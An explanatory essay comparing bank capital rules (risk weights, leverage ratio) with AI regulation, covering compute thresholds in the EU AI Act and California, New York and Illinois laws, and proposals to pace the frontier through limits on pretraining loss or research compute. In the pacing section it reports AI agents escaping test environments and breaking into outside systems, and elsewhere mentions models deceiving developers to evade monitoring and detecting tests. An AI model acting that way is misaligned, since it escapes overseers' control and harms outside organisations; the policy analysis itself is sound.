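# Detailed technical rules versus blunt robust limits in AI regulation

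## Bank capital rules and the basic terms of AI regulation

The regulation of advanced artificial intelligence relies on two kinds of rule. One sets a simple numerical threshold, such as the amount of computation used to build an AI system, and attaches legal consequences to crossing it. The other requires the companies that build these systems to test them for dangerous abilities, judge the results and adopt safeguards to match. Simple thresholds are easy to check but only loosely related to danger. Detailed testing rules address the danger itself, but they depend on measurements that may be wrong or that a company may have reason to distort. Some people want hard numerical limits and others want detailed testing rules. A third group would let each developer write its own safety plan and penalise it for breaking the plan, and a fourth would use a simple threshold as a backstop to detailed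 rules.

Bank supervisors have argued over much the same choice since the 1980s. They have tried a fairly blunt rule, a highly detailed one, and both together, and enough banks have failed in that time to provide evidence of how the rules perform.

### Capital, risk weights and the leverage ratio

A bank funds its loans and investments mostly with borrowed money, chiefly deposits. The rest, called capital, is money shareholders paid in and profits the bank kept. Losses reduce capital first, so a bank with assets of 100 and capital of 3 can lose 3 before it owes more than it owns. Regulators set a minimum for capital because shareholders tend to prefer having little of it. With less capital, the same profit gives a higher return on each unit of it, while depositors, insurers and taxpayers bear part of the cost if the bank fails.

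The dispute is over what to measure capital against. A risk-weighted rule requires more capital for assets judged riskier. The regulator or the bank's own model assigns each asset a percentage weight, and the requirement applies to the weighted total. The leverage ratio is capital divided by total exposures, with no adjustment for risk.

Take a bank that holds 50 of government bonds, weighted 0%, and 50 of mortgages, weighted 35%. Its risk-weighted assets are

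0 × 50 + 0.35 × 50 = 17.5.

A risk-weighted requirement of 6% comes to 1.05 of capital. A leverage ratio of 3% applies to the full 100 and comes to 3. The bank has to satisfy both rules, so it needs at least 3 of capital. If it held only 1.05, a 2.1% fall in the value of the mortgages would wipe it out. Holding 3 raises that threshold to 6%.

Changing the portfolio, or the weights, shows what each rule responds to.

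| What the bank holds | Risk-weighted assets | 6% risk-weighted rule | 3% leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 bonds, 50 mortgages at 35% | 17.5 | 1.05 | 3 |
| The same, but the bank's own model puts the mortgages at 15% | 7.5 | 0.45 | 3 |
| 17.5 bonds, 32.5 company loans at 100%, 50 mortgages at 35% | 50 | 3 | 3 |
| 50 company loans at 100%, 50 mortgages at 35% | 67.5 | 4.05 | 3 |

The argument for the leverage ratio is that its requirement stays the same if the bank's model is too optimistic about mortgages, while the risk-weighted requirement falls by more than half. The argument against it, also shown in the table, is that a bank that already holds 3 of capital can swap 32.5 of government bonds for company loans, which are much riskier, without needing more capital. Economists call this risk-shifting, which means taking more risk in a form that a rule does not measure because the rule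 limits another form.

### The argument for a simpler rule

International bank capital standards come from the Basel Committee, a group of supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, whose agreements take effect once countries write them into their own law. The best-known attack on the direction of these standards is *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), a speech to a gathering of central bankers by Haldane and Madouros, two Bank of England officials. They argued that supervisors had responded to a complicated financial system with complicated rules when they should have used simple ones. The title refers to how a dog catches a frisbee, by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant, without solving equations of motion.

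Basel I, the 1988 agreement on bank capital, ran to 30 pages and used five risk weights between 0% and 100%. Anyone could work out a bank's requirement with pen and paper. During the 1990s banks found ways to exploit the bluntness of the rule, so supervisors moved to finer ones. In 1996 they let banks use internal models to set capital against trading risks. In 2004 Basel II extended this to ordinary lending, offering lower capital charges to encourage banks to adopt models, and ran to 347 pages. Basel III was agreed in 2010, after the financial crisis. Together with Basel II and an interim revision, it runs to 616 pages, of which about 270 are new.

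The speech has better measures of complexity than page counts. The number of calculations behind a large bank's capital requirement had risen from fewer than ten to several million within a generation. A typical credit risk model used 20 to 30 years of data, about the length of one crisis cycle. The statistical case for simple rules starts from this combination of many estimates and little data.

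Haldane and Madouros then compared the pre-crisis capital of failed and surviving banks, using a sample of about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. They counted a bank as failed if it later went into resolution (an official winding-up or restructuring) or needed government intervention, which 37 did. Before the crisis, the failed banks' leverage ratios were on average 1.2 percentage points lower than the survivors', a difference significant at the 1% level, while their risk-weighted capital ratios did not differ significantly. In a regression that included both measures, only the leverage ratio predicted failure.

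A second sample, of some 8,500 insured US banks, gave the opposite result. Most of these banks were small and regional, and 442 failed from 2007 onwards. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, while the leverage ratio was not significant. Haldane and Madouros offered two explanations. Small banks' risks may be simple enough for risk weights to capture. Or US banks, which already had to meet a leverage ratio, may have responded by buying riskier assets, which only the risk-weighted ratio picks up.

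The second explanation matters for the first sample too. In 2006 no international rule limited leverage, so many of the large banks had no regulatory reason to manage their leverage ratio. A measure can be informative while nobody is managing it and lose much of its value once it becomes a target, which is known as Goodhart's law. The speech acknowledges this, and it comes closer to recommending equal footing for the two measures, although its evidence would justify putting the leverage ratio first. It also argues that the level matters, because the new international minimum was 3% and the largest banks would have needed a ratio above 7% to guard against failure in that crisis.

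### What banks did under each rule

Better evidence on internal models comes from Germany, where banks moved to model-based capital rules in stages, which let economists compare loans under the old and new rules. Under the new rules, a bank estimates how likely a borrower is to default, and a lower estimate means it needs less capital. In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) used loan-level data and found that banks systematically underreported risk, especially where they had more to gain. In a working-paper version, Behn and colleagues estimated that actual default rates exceeded predicted rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. For loans with a predicted default rate of 1%, that would mean an actual rate of 1.5% to 2%.

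Honest error could explain some of this, but it explains less well why the error was larger where banks had more to gain from it. According to an earlier version of *The limits of model-based regulation*, loans made under the model-based approach had higher default and loss rates than other loans, lower risk weights, and higher interest rates. The banks apparently charged borrowers for a risk that they left out of the figures they gave their supervisor, which makes honest error even harder to believe. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, the three economists concluded that simpler and more transparent rules would do more for financial stability. The study covers only one country and one reform, though, and while it shows that banks' own models made them look safer than they were, it doesn't show that a simple rule would have worked better.

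The leverage ratio can also encourage risk-taking. Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang (2018), in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, modelled a bank under the Basel III leverage ratio and tested the model's predictions on data from banks in the European Union. A bank that the ratio binds has an incentive to take more risk, as in the swap of bonds for company loans above. But the ratio also forces the bank to hold more capital, and in their analysis the benefit of that capital should more than outweigh the added risk. Risk-shifting is therefore a real drawback of a blunt limit, but in this setting it is too small to defeat the limit's purpose. This conclusion depends on the limit also raising the bank's capital, since capital absorbs the losses from the riskier assets.

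### Why Basel III kept both, and what happens when the backstop binds

Basel III kept the risk-weighted rule as the main requirement and added the leverage ratio as a backstop, a simple requirement that applies regardless of the detailed risk assessment, in case that assessment is wrong. The three US federal bank regulators (the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC) explain the reasoning in their joint *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2025). Risk-weighted requirements make a bank hold more capital when it takes more risk, which a leverage ratio cannot do. A leverage ratio limits the damage when both banks and regulators underestimate risk, and it still works when risk is hard to measure.

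This arrangement assumes that the backstop, the leverage ratio, usually requires less capital than the main rule. In the United States that stopped being true. Under a 2014 rule, the parent companies of the largest and most interconnected banking groups (eight today) needed capital of more than 5% of total exposures to avoid limits on dividends and bonuses. Their insured banks needed 6% to count as well capitalised. Over the following decade, US government bonds outside the Federal Reserve's main portfolio grew from $10 trillion to $24 trillion. These bonds add nothing to risk-weighted assets but count in full towards total exposures, so the more of them a bank holds, the more likely the leverage ratio is to bind. The regulators estimated that between mid-2021 and the end of 2024 it was the binding requirement 60% of the time, on average, for seven of the eight groups, and 87% of the time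 for their main banks.

A bank in that position needs more capital to expand even its safest business, and it has a reason to prefer riskier assets. Under the 5% requirement, a dollar of government bonds and a dollar of company loans each needed 5 cents of capital, but the loans earned more. Under the risk-weighted rules, the loans needed 12.3 cents on average and the bonds needed none. Regulators worried most about trading in government bonds, a large, low-margin business in which these groups are the main dealers. When that market stopped functioning normally in March 2020, regulators excluded government bonds and deposits at the Federal Reserve from the leverage calculation for a year.

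Regulators could make the leverage ratio a backstop again by raising the risk-weighted requirement above it or by lowering the leverage requirement itself. At least one respondent to the consultation proposed raising the risk-weighted requirement, but the regulators chose to lower the leverage requirement. Since 1 April 2026 the parent companies have had to meet the 3% minimum plus half of a surcharge that reflects how much damage the group's failure would do. For their banks, the addition cannot exceed 1 percentage point. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC estimated that the change would cut required capital by $13 billion, or less than 2%, at the parent companies, and by $219 billion, or about 28%, at their main banks.

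On average, the leverage requirement for the parent companies fell from about 100% of the risk-weighted requirement to about 75%. The risk-weighted figure would now have to drop by a further quarter before the leverage ratio became the binding constraint, so the backstop catches large errors in the risk weights but not small ones. Critics also objected that the new figure depends on a surcharge, which is set by a score based on size, complexity and other indicators of risk. They argued that tying a leverage ratio to such a score sacrifices some of the simplicity and insensitivity to risk that justified it.

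The Federal Reserve's governors split over the rule. Miran (2025), in *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule*, supported the change, arguing that a leverage ratio should not bind in the ordinary course of business. He also wanted to permanently exclude government bonds and central bank reserves from the calculation. Barr (2025), in a dissent of the same title, objected that the rule weakened the backstop and doubted that it would make the bond market more resilient. Cook (2025) dissented over the size of the cut at the insured banks. The Federal Reserve (2025) answered part of this concern in its announcement, stating that limits at the parent company would generally stop the freed capital from going to shareholders.

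The limited early reports favour the supporters. On 1 October 2026, *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function* (Campbell, 2026) reported a statement by Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, that banks were using the new room to hold more government bonds. This is a regulator's account of its own rule after six months, and it does not establish what else the banks did with the room. The opponents' main fear is that banks will have too little capital in a crisis, which cannot be tested until a crisis occurs.

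For small banks, the United States has moved the opposite way. A community bank can skip the risk-weighted calculation if it meets a leverage ratio. *CBLR overhaul opens door to 348 more banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that only 60 community banks remain excluded from this option after a recent overhaul. Haldane and Madouros's evidence suggests that risk weights work best for small banks. But the option required a leverage ratio of 9% in late 2025, three times the international minimum, and a blunt rule at that level leaves much more room for error.

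### The terms of AI regulation

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication. For a standard language model a good approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

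where tokens are the word fragments in the training text. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to pass through the model and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Someone who knows only the hardware can arrive at the same figure: 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 90 days, also come to about 3 × 10²⁵.

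In the pretraining stage, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks such as programming jobs, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Inference compute is the computation a finished model uses to run. A model that reasons for longer, or makes many attempts at a problem, uses more inference compute and often gets better results, but its training compute stays the same.

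A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous. For example, testers might check whether a model can break into a simulated company network. Success is strong evidence that the model has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a better-designed attempt might have succeeded.

Training compute resembles a bank's total exposures because both can be measured without judging how risky they are. Capability evaluations are closer to risk weights, and developers run many of them on their own models, much as banks estimate their own risks. However, a leverage ratio makes a bank hold capital, which absorbs losses whatever their cause. A compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which legal duties begin, creates no such reserve, so any protection it gives has to come from those duties.

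Those duties apply mainly to frontier models, which are at or near the highest current capability, and to frontier developers, the companies that train them. Because the frontier moves every few months, some laws define the term using figures for compute and revenue.

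## What AI laws now require and which companies they cover

The four laws that matter most to frontier developers in December 2026 are the European Union's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. All four use training compute to determine which models they cover, and leave most of the testing to the developer. The EU and California laws already apply, while the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

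The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations is older than the state laws that now use it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 adopted it in 2023 to decide which developers had to report to the federal government, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's legislature also used it in SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, partly because a rule aimed at the largest models could miss equally dangerous smaller ones.

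| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties 2 August 2025, enforcement 2 August 2026 |
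| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, report incidents within 15 days | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, but with 72 hours to report incidents; file a disclosure statement | Attorney General, and an office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
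| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Attorney General, and the state's emergency management agency | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. Heavier duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a legal category for the most capable models, whose reach or potential for harm could affect the EU as a whole.

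A model belongs in that category if it has "high-impact capabilities". Under *Article 51* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the law presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a provider above the threshold can contest the presumption by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it poses no systemic risk. The threshold therefore determines who must make the case, which is the provider for models above it and the Commission for models below it.

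According to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition, or of it becoming known that the model will meet it. Since a company can calculate the compute of a training run from its plans, this duty can begin before training ends. The provider must then evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, and assess and reduce the systemic risks it finds. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, the evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The European Commission also lists duties to report serious incidents and to protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

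For the first year the Commission could not enforce any of these rules. On 2 August 2026 it gained powers to demand documents, access models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines, which Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes as significant. The European Commission's *Article 101* lets it fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. The percentage cap in the table exceeds the €15 million cap once a company's turnover passes €500 million, and a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

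Besides imposing fines, the European Commission may request under *Article 93* that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that fails to comply with the request can be fined under Article 101.

### The state laws

No comparable federal law exists. The three state laws fit together so closely that *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2026) describes them as an apparently deliberate set. Their central definitions are almost identical. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The definition does not mention inference compute. A company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous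 calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and must meet much more extensive requirements.

California's SB 53 came first, signed by Governor Newsom on 29 September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The enacted text requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of models it uses only internally (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). The state sets none of the capability thresholds itself, but it can penalise a developer for breaking the developer's own framework.

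Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties. With each new model they must publish basic facts such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions. They must also report critical safety incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. However, in California, New York and Illinois, the civil penalties for breaking these duties apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up that trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and did not report a critical safety incident would break the law, but none of the three acts sets a fine for it.

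The duty to report critical safety incidents is also narrower than it sounds. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (its parameters, which are enough to run a copy) counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

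New York's law was stricter when the governor first signed it. The original text barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm (Counsel Stack, *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*). The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It drops that ban and follows California's law closely (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). It also cuts the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

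New York's act goes beyond California's in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. A new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, will administer the act, and large frontier developers will pay the office's costs. These developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement is lighter than a typical licence, since the statement need only list names, addresses, major owners and contact people, although the office can ask for more. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*.

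Illinois also requires outside audits, which the other two states do not, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to unredacted documents. It forbids the auditor and the developer to hold a financial interest in each other, and it forbids payment that depends on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has complied with the act, including its requirement that the developer follow its own framework, so a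 developer with a weak framework could pass by following it.

All the state penalties are much smaller than the European ones. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $1 million state fine is 0.005% of revenue, while the European maximum is 3%. Fines for several violations could add up to more, and a developer may care more about its reputation than about the fine, but the fine alone would rarely change a decision about a major model.

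### Which companies fall inside the thresholds

The European threshold is a tenth of the American one, so some models exceed only the European one. The model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens in the earlier example took about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The EU would presume that it poses systemic risk, but California, New York and Illinois would not count it as a frontier model, no matter how rich its developer is. The 10,000 chips that trained it in 90 days would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

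Revenue matters only once a company has passed the compute threshold. A start-up with revenue of $50 million that trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would be a frontier developer but would not need a safety framework, unless it belonged to a larger group whose combined revenue exceeded $500 million. A retailer with revenue of $100 billion that only used other companies' models would have no obligations under the state laws. A foreign company that offers its model in New York can also be covered, because that state's act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated even partly there.

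These thresholds may change. The Commission can amend the European figure through secondary legislation and has said it is under review. In California only the legislature can change the definitions, but the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027. SB 53 directs the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that a company can apply before it starts training, and that outsiders can verify. Training compute meets these criteria fairly well, although outsiders may have to estimate it from a developer's hardware. The department must judge separately, from the scientific evidence, how well a definition tracks danger.

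### Triggers, floors and caps

The same number in a law can serve as a trigger, a floor or a cap. A trigger starts duties, so a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations might have to publish a safety framework. A floor sets a duty that good test results cannot remove, so the developer might have to protect the model's weights to a fixed standard, however harmless the model looks in tests. A cap forbids going further, so nobody would be allowed to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

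The compute thresholds in all four laws trigger a set of duties. They don't forbid training a larger model or require stronger safeguards as compute rises. A developer whose model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations has the same duties as one whose model took a hundred times more.

The leverage ratio requires a bank to hold capital in proportion to its exposures. A bank that doubles its exposures must double its capital, so the ratio also caps the exposures a bank can have with a given amount of capital. A compute threshold is more like the rule that selects the eight largest US banking groups for stricter treatment. That rule determines which groups need extra capital, while other rules set the amount.

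The comparison with banking gives today's compute thresholds little support, because leverage limits are binding requirements, while the thresholds mainly determine who must write reports. Any evidence that leverage limits make banks safer might help the case for a compute floor or a compute cap, if compute tracked danger well enough.

The state laws come a little closer than the EU's to setting a fixed minimum. A provider can avoid the EU's heavier duties by showing that its model's capabilities pose no systemic risk. In California, a large developer must publish a framework once it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever the model's test results. But this is a duty to have a plan and follow it. A particular model's safeguards still depend on the developer's own framework and, usually, its own test results.

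The legal powers that come closest to stopping a model depend on judgement rather than a compute figure. The Commission can request a recall only if it judges the step necessary and appropriate. New York's abandoned ban would have depended on whether a risk was unreasonable. Both concern a model's release, and neither limits how large a model a company may train.

### What corresponds to capital, risk weights and bank examiners

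Several parts of bank regulation have a rough counterpart in AI, but the parts that make a leverage ratio work do not.

| In banking | What it does | Nearest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total exposures | Measure size without judging risk | Training compute |
| Risk weights | Make the requirement rise with risk | Capability tiers, such as "Critical" in cybersecurity, which developers define for themselves |
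| Internal models | Let a bank estimate its own risks | Capability evaluations that developers run on their own models |
| Bank examiners | Check a bank's figures and conduct | The EU's AI Office, which can obtain access to models; Illinois's private auditors from 2028 |
| Leverage ratio | Sets a limit that no risk assessment can relax | Nothing |
| Money as the unit of loss | Puts different risks on one scale | Nothing |
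| Capital | Absorbs losses whatever their cause | Nothing |

Some parts of the AI laws are only weak counterparts to bank regulation. International agreements define how banks calculate risk weights, so supervisors can compare one bank with another. The state AI laws let each developer choose its own capability thresholds, so two developers could legally put the same model in different tiers.

A deeper problem is that AI risks have no common unit of loss. A bank can add its losses on mortgages to its losses on company loans because both are measured in money. None of the four AI laws requires a developer to express the risk from a model as an expected loss, and there is no agreed way to compare a small chance of helping someone make a pathogen with a larger chance of a costly cyberattack. Without a common unit, a regulator cannot set a requirement as a percentage of a total, such as 3%. The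 state laws put figures on harm only to define which risks are catastrophic. They define a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

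It is also hard to catch a developer that underestimates its risks. The German loan study could show that banks' models were too optimistic because thousands of borrowers later repaid or defaulted. The catastrophes these laws describe are too rare to provide a similar record, so a developer's estimate could be badly wrong for years without anyone being able to prove it from outcomes.

Bank capital has no counterpart in these laws because it covers losses on the bank's own loans and investments, whereas most victims of an AI catastrophe would have no connection to the developer. None of the four laws requires a developer to hold money or insurance against such harm. A reserve could compensate survivors but could not stop an epidemic. AI safeguards are also more specialised than capital. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens does not prevent theft of the model's weights, and securing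 the weights does not stop a paying customer from misusing the model.

The ability to withdraw a model quickly is more general because it can limit further harm from many causes. But once the model's weights have been published for download or stolen, the developer cannot withdraw the copies other people hold, even if ordered to.

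## The case for hard numerical limits on AI development

Under today's laws, a developer that crosses a compute threshold takes on duties but may still train models as large as it likes. Some researchers, including senior people at frontier developers, want a numerical limit that no developer may cross. Their proposals became much more concrete in the second half of 2026, after a run of incidents. Over the summer, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from their test environments and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity, and that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for "pacing" the frontier.

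Pacing means deliberately delaying when models reach a given level of ability. The main worry behind it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors, until progress is too fast for people to check and control the results.

### Why a crude limit could work better than a precise one

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with much cruder rules than a direct limit on risk, although it describes a risk limit as the ideal regime if done well. The paper was published through the AI Futures Project, a research organisation that wants AI development to slow down. Under a risk limit, independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government would forbid any company to run more than, for example, a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month.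 This would take longer to prepare than cruder rules, and because risk assessment is subjective, a malicious or incompetent government could more easily misuse it.

The main reason to settle for a cruder limit is that risk is hard to measure. To enforce a 1% limit on risk, an assessor would have to tell a risk of 0.5% from a risk of 2%, for an event that has never happened. Capability evaluations cover only part of the risk, and even that part is becoming harder to assess. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for the evaluation group METR that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, expects models to become more aware of when they are being tested, which would make good behaviour in a test less informative.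 Pachocki also doesn't know which abilities will appear next, and thinks developers may not be testing for them.

A developer can also easily shape its own safety case, which is the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to train or release. The developer usually chooses the tests, the assumptions and the standard of proof, and it may lose billions of dollars if the system is judged unsafe. German banks underreported risk most where they had most to gain, even though the risks they were estimating were far better understood than those of AI. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, accept that companies could game a numerical limit, but they consider it harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case.

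Rivals can also agree on a number more easily than on a judgement. Two companies that may never agree on whether a model is dangerous can still agree on whether its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. If each will slow down only when the other does, both need to detect a breach quickly. A numerical limit could make this possible, but it mostly hasn't yet. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the compute rules in the EU and in President Biden's executive order relied on figures that companies reported themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

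A cap on AI development would only give developers and governments more time, so its value depends on what they do before it ends. It would not absorb losses, as bank capital does.

### A limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki's proposal, which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, would limit how well a model can predict text at the end of pretraining. Developers would run the model on text it has never seen and calculate

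loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it),

where N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity, the word in Pachocki's title, is the exponential of this loss, so a limit on one is a limit on the other.

OpenAI also released its models' scores on a sample of its internal code. The last row below gives Pachocki's forecast. The losses and abilities in the other rows come from KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German summary of the proposal. The probabilities are geometric averages, calculated on the assumption that the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual.

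| Model | Loss | Probability given to the right token | What came with it, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Usable step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | below 0.80 | above 45% | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to long-open mathematical problems |
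| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | "Transformative" abilities that nobody can yet name |

Developers would first agree on a limit, based on loss and other measurements, and on a concrete milestone that would lift it. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Every developer would commit to staying within the limit until the field reached the milestone, after which a new limit and a new milestone would apply. Developers would also agree on how to evaluate models and how to probe one another's safety cases for weaknesses. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, points out that Pachocki names neither the first limit nor a start date. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supports the idea.

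Limiting loss has a large advantage over limiting training compute because loss falls when a better algorithm improves prediction. A compute limit would miss that improvement if the algorithm produced a stronger model from the same number of operations. Loss also works the same way as a measure whether people or AI systems did the research. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who calls loss a natural metric for limits in many possible pacing regimes.

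A numerical limit could soon constrain developers. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster than before. At that rate, a developer would go from a loss of 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the earlier rate.

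One of the four difficulties Pachocki names is that scores from different companies are hard to compare, partly because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, each with a total loss of 800. If one splits the page into 1,000 tokens, it scores 0.80 per token. If the other splits it into 1,250, it scores 0.64 and seems to have broken a rule against going below 0.70. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, complains that a naive comparison would put Anthropic at this disadvantage, since its models use many more tokens per word. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is not hard. They appear to be right, because dividing the total loss by the number of characters would give both models in the example the same score. A neutral body would still have to choose the test text, because OpenAI's scores come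 from its own private code.

Loss also has no direct connection to any particular task. Regulators can't tell from a score of 0.70 whether a model can design a pathogen or break into a bank, so they have little basis for choosing a limit. No one knows the lowest loss a model could reach. Near that minimum, a very small reduction in loss might bring a large gain in ability, and limits set at equal intervals would then allow larger and larger gains.

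The most serious difficulty with loss is that it doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can make a model far more capable without lowering its pretraining loss. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that even among downloadable models with the same loss, capabilities have improved about half as fast as those of the best downloadable models.

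Larsen, Lifland and Westover assessed a simple version of the proposal for the AI Futures Project, in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They concluded that it would be good, but less good than other ways of pacing. They were not very worried about comparing losses between companies, since a third party could build a shared test set. Loss is not linked to specific tasks and its floor is unknown, which makes it harder to decide when to impose a limit, but they think the case for slowing down is already clear. They worried much more about training after pretraining, because today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They also worried that companies would game the limit and that unused research advances would build up while it was in force. They would still support a loss limit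 with a credible adjudicator as a first standard, to which companies could add others.

Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own loss curve and welcomed work on shared measures. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cautioned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit and that a complete regime would need to mitigate them. Two of the leading developers have therefore disclosed the relevant figures, but neither has accepted a limit.

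### A cap on compute for capabilities research

The AI Futures Project's preferred alternatives limit what goes into research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their compute, independent auditors verify the figures, and companies then shift compute away from research that makes models more capable. The paper's main estimate assumes that this research is capped at 15% of a company's compute.

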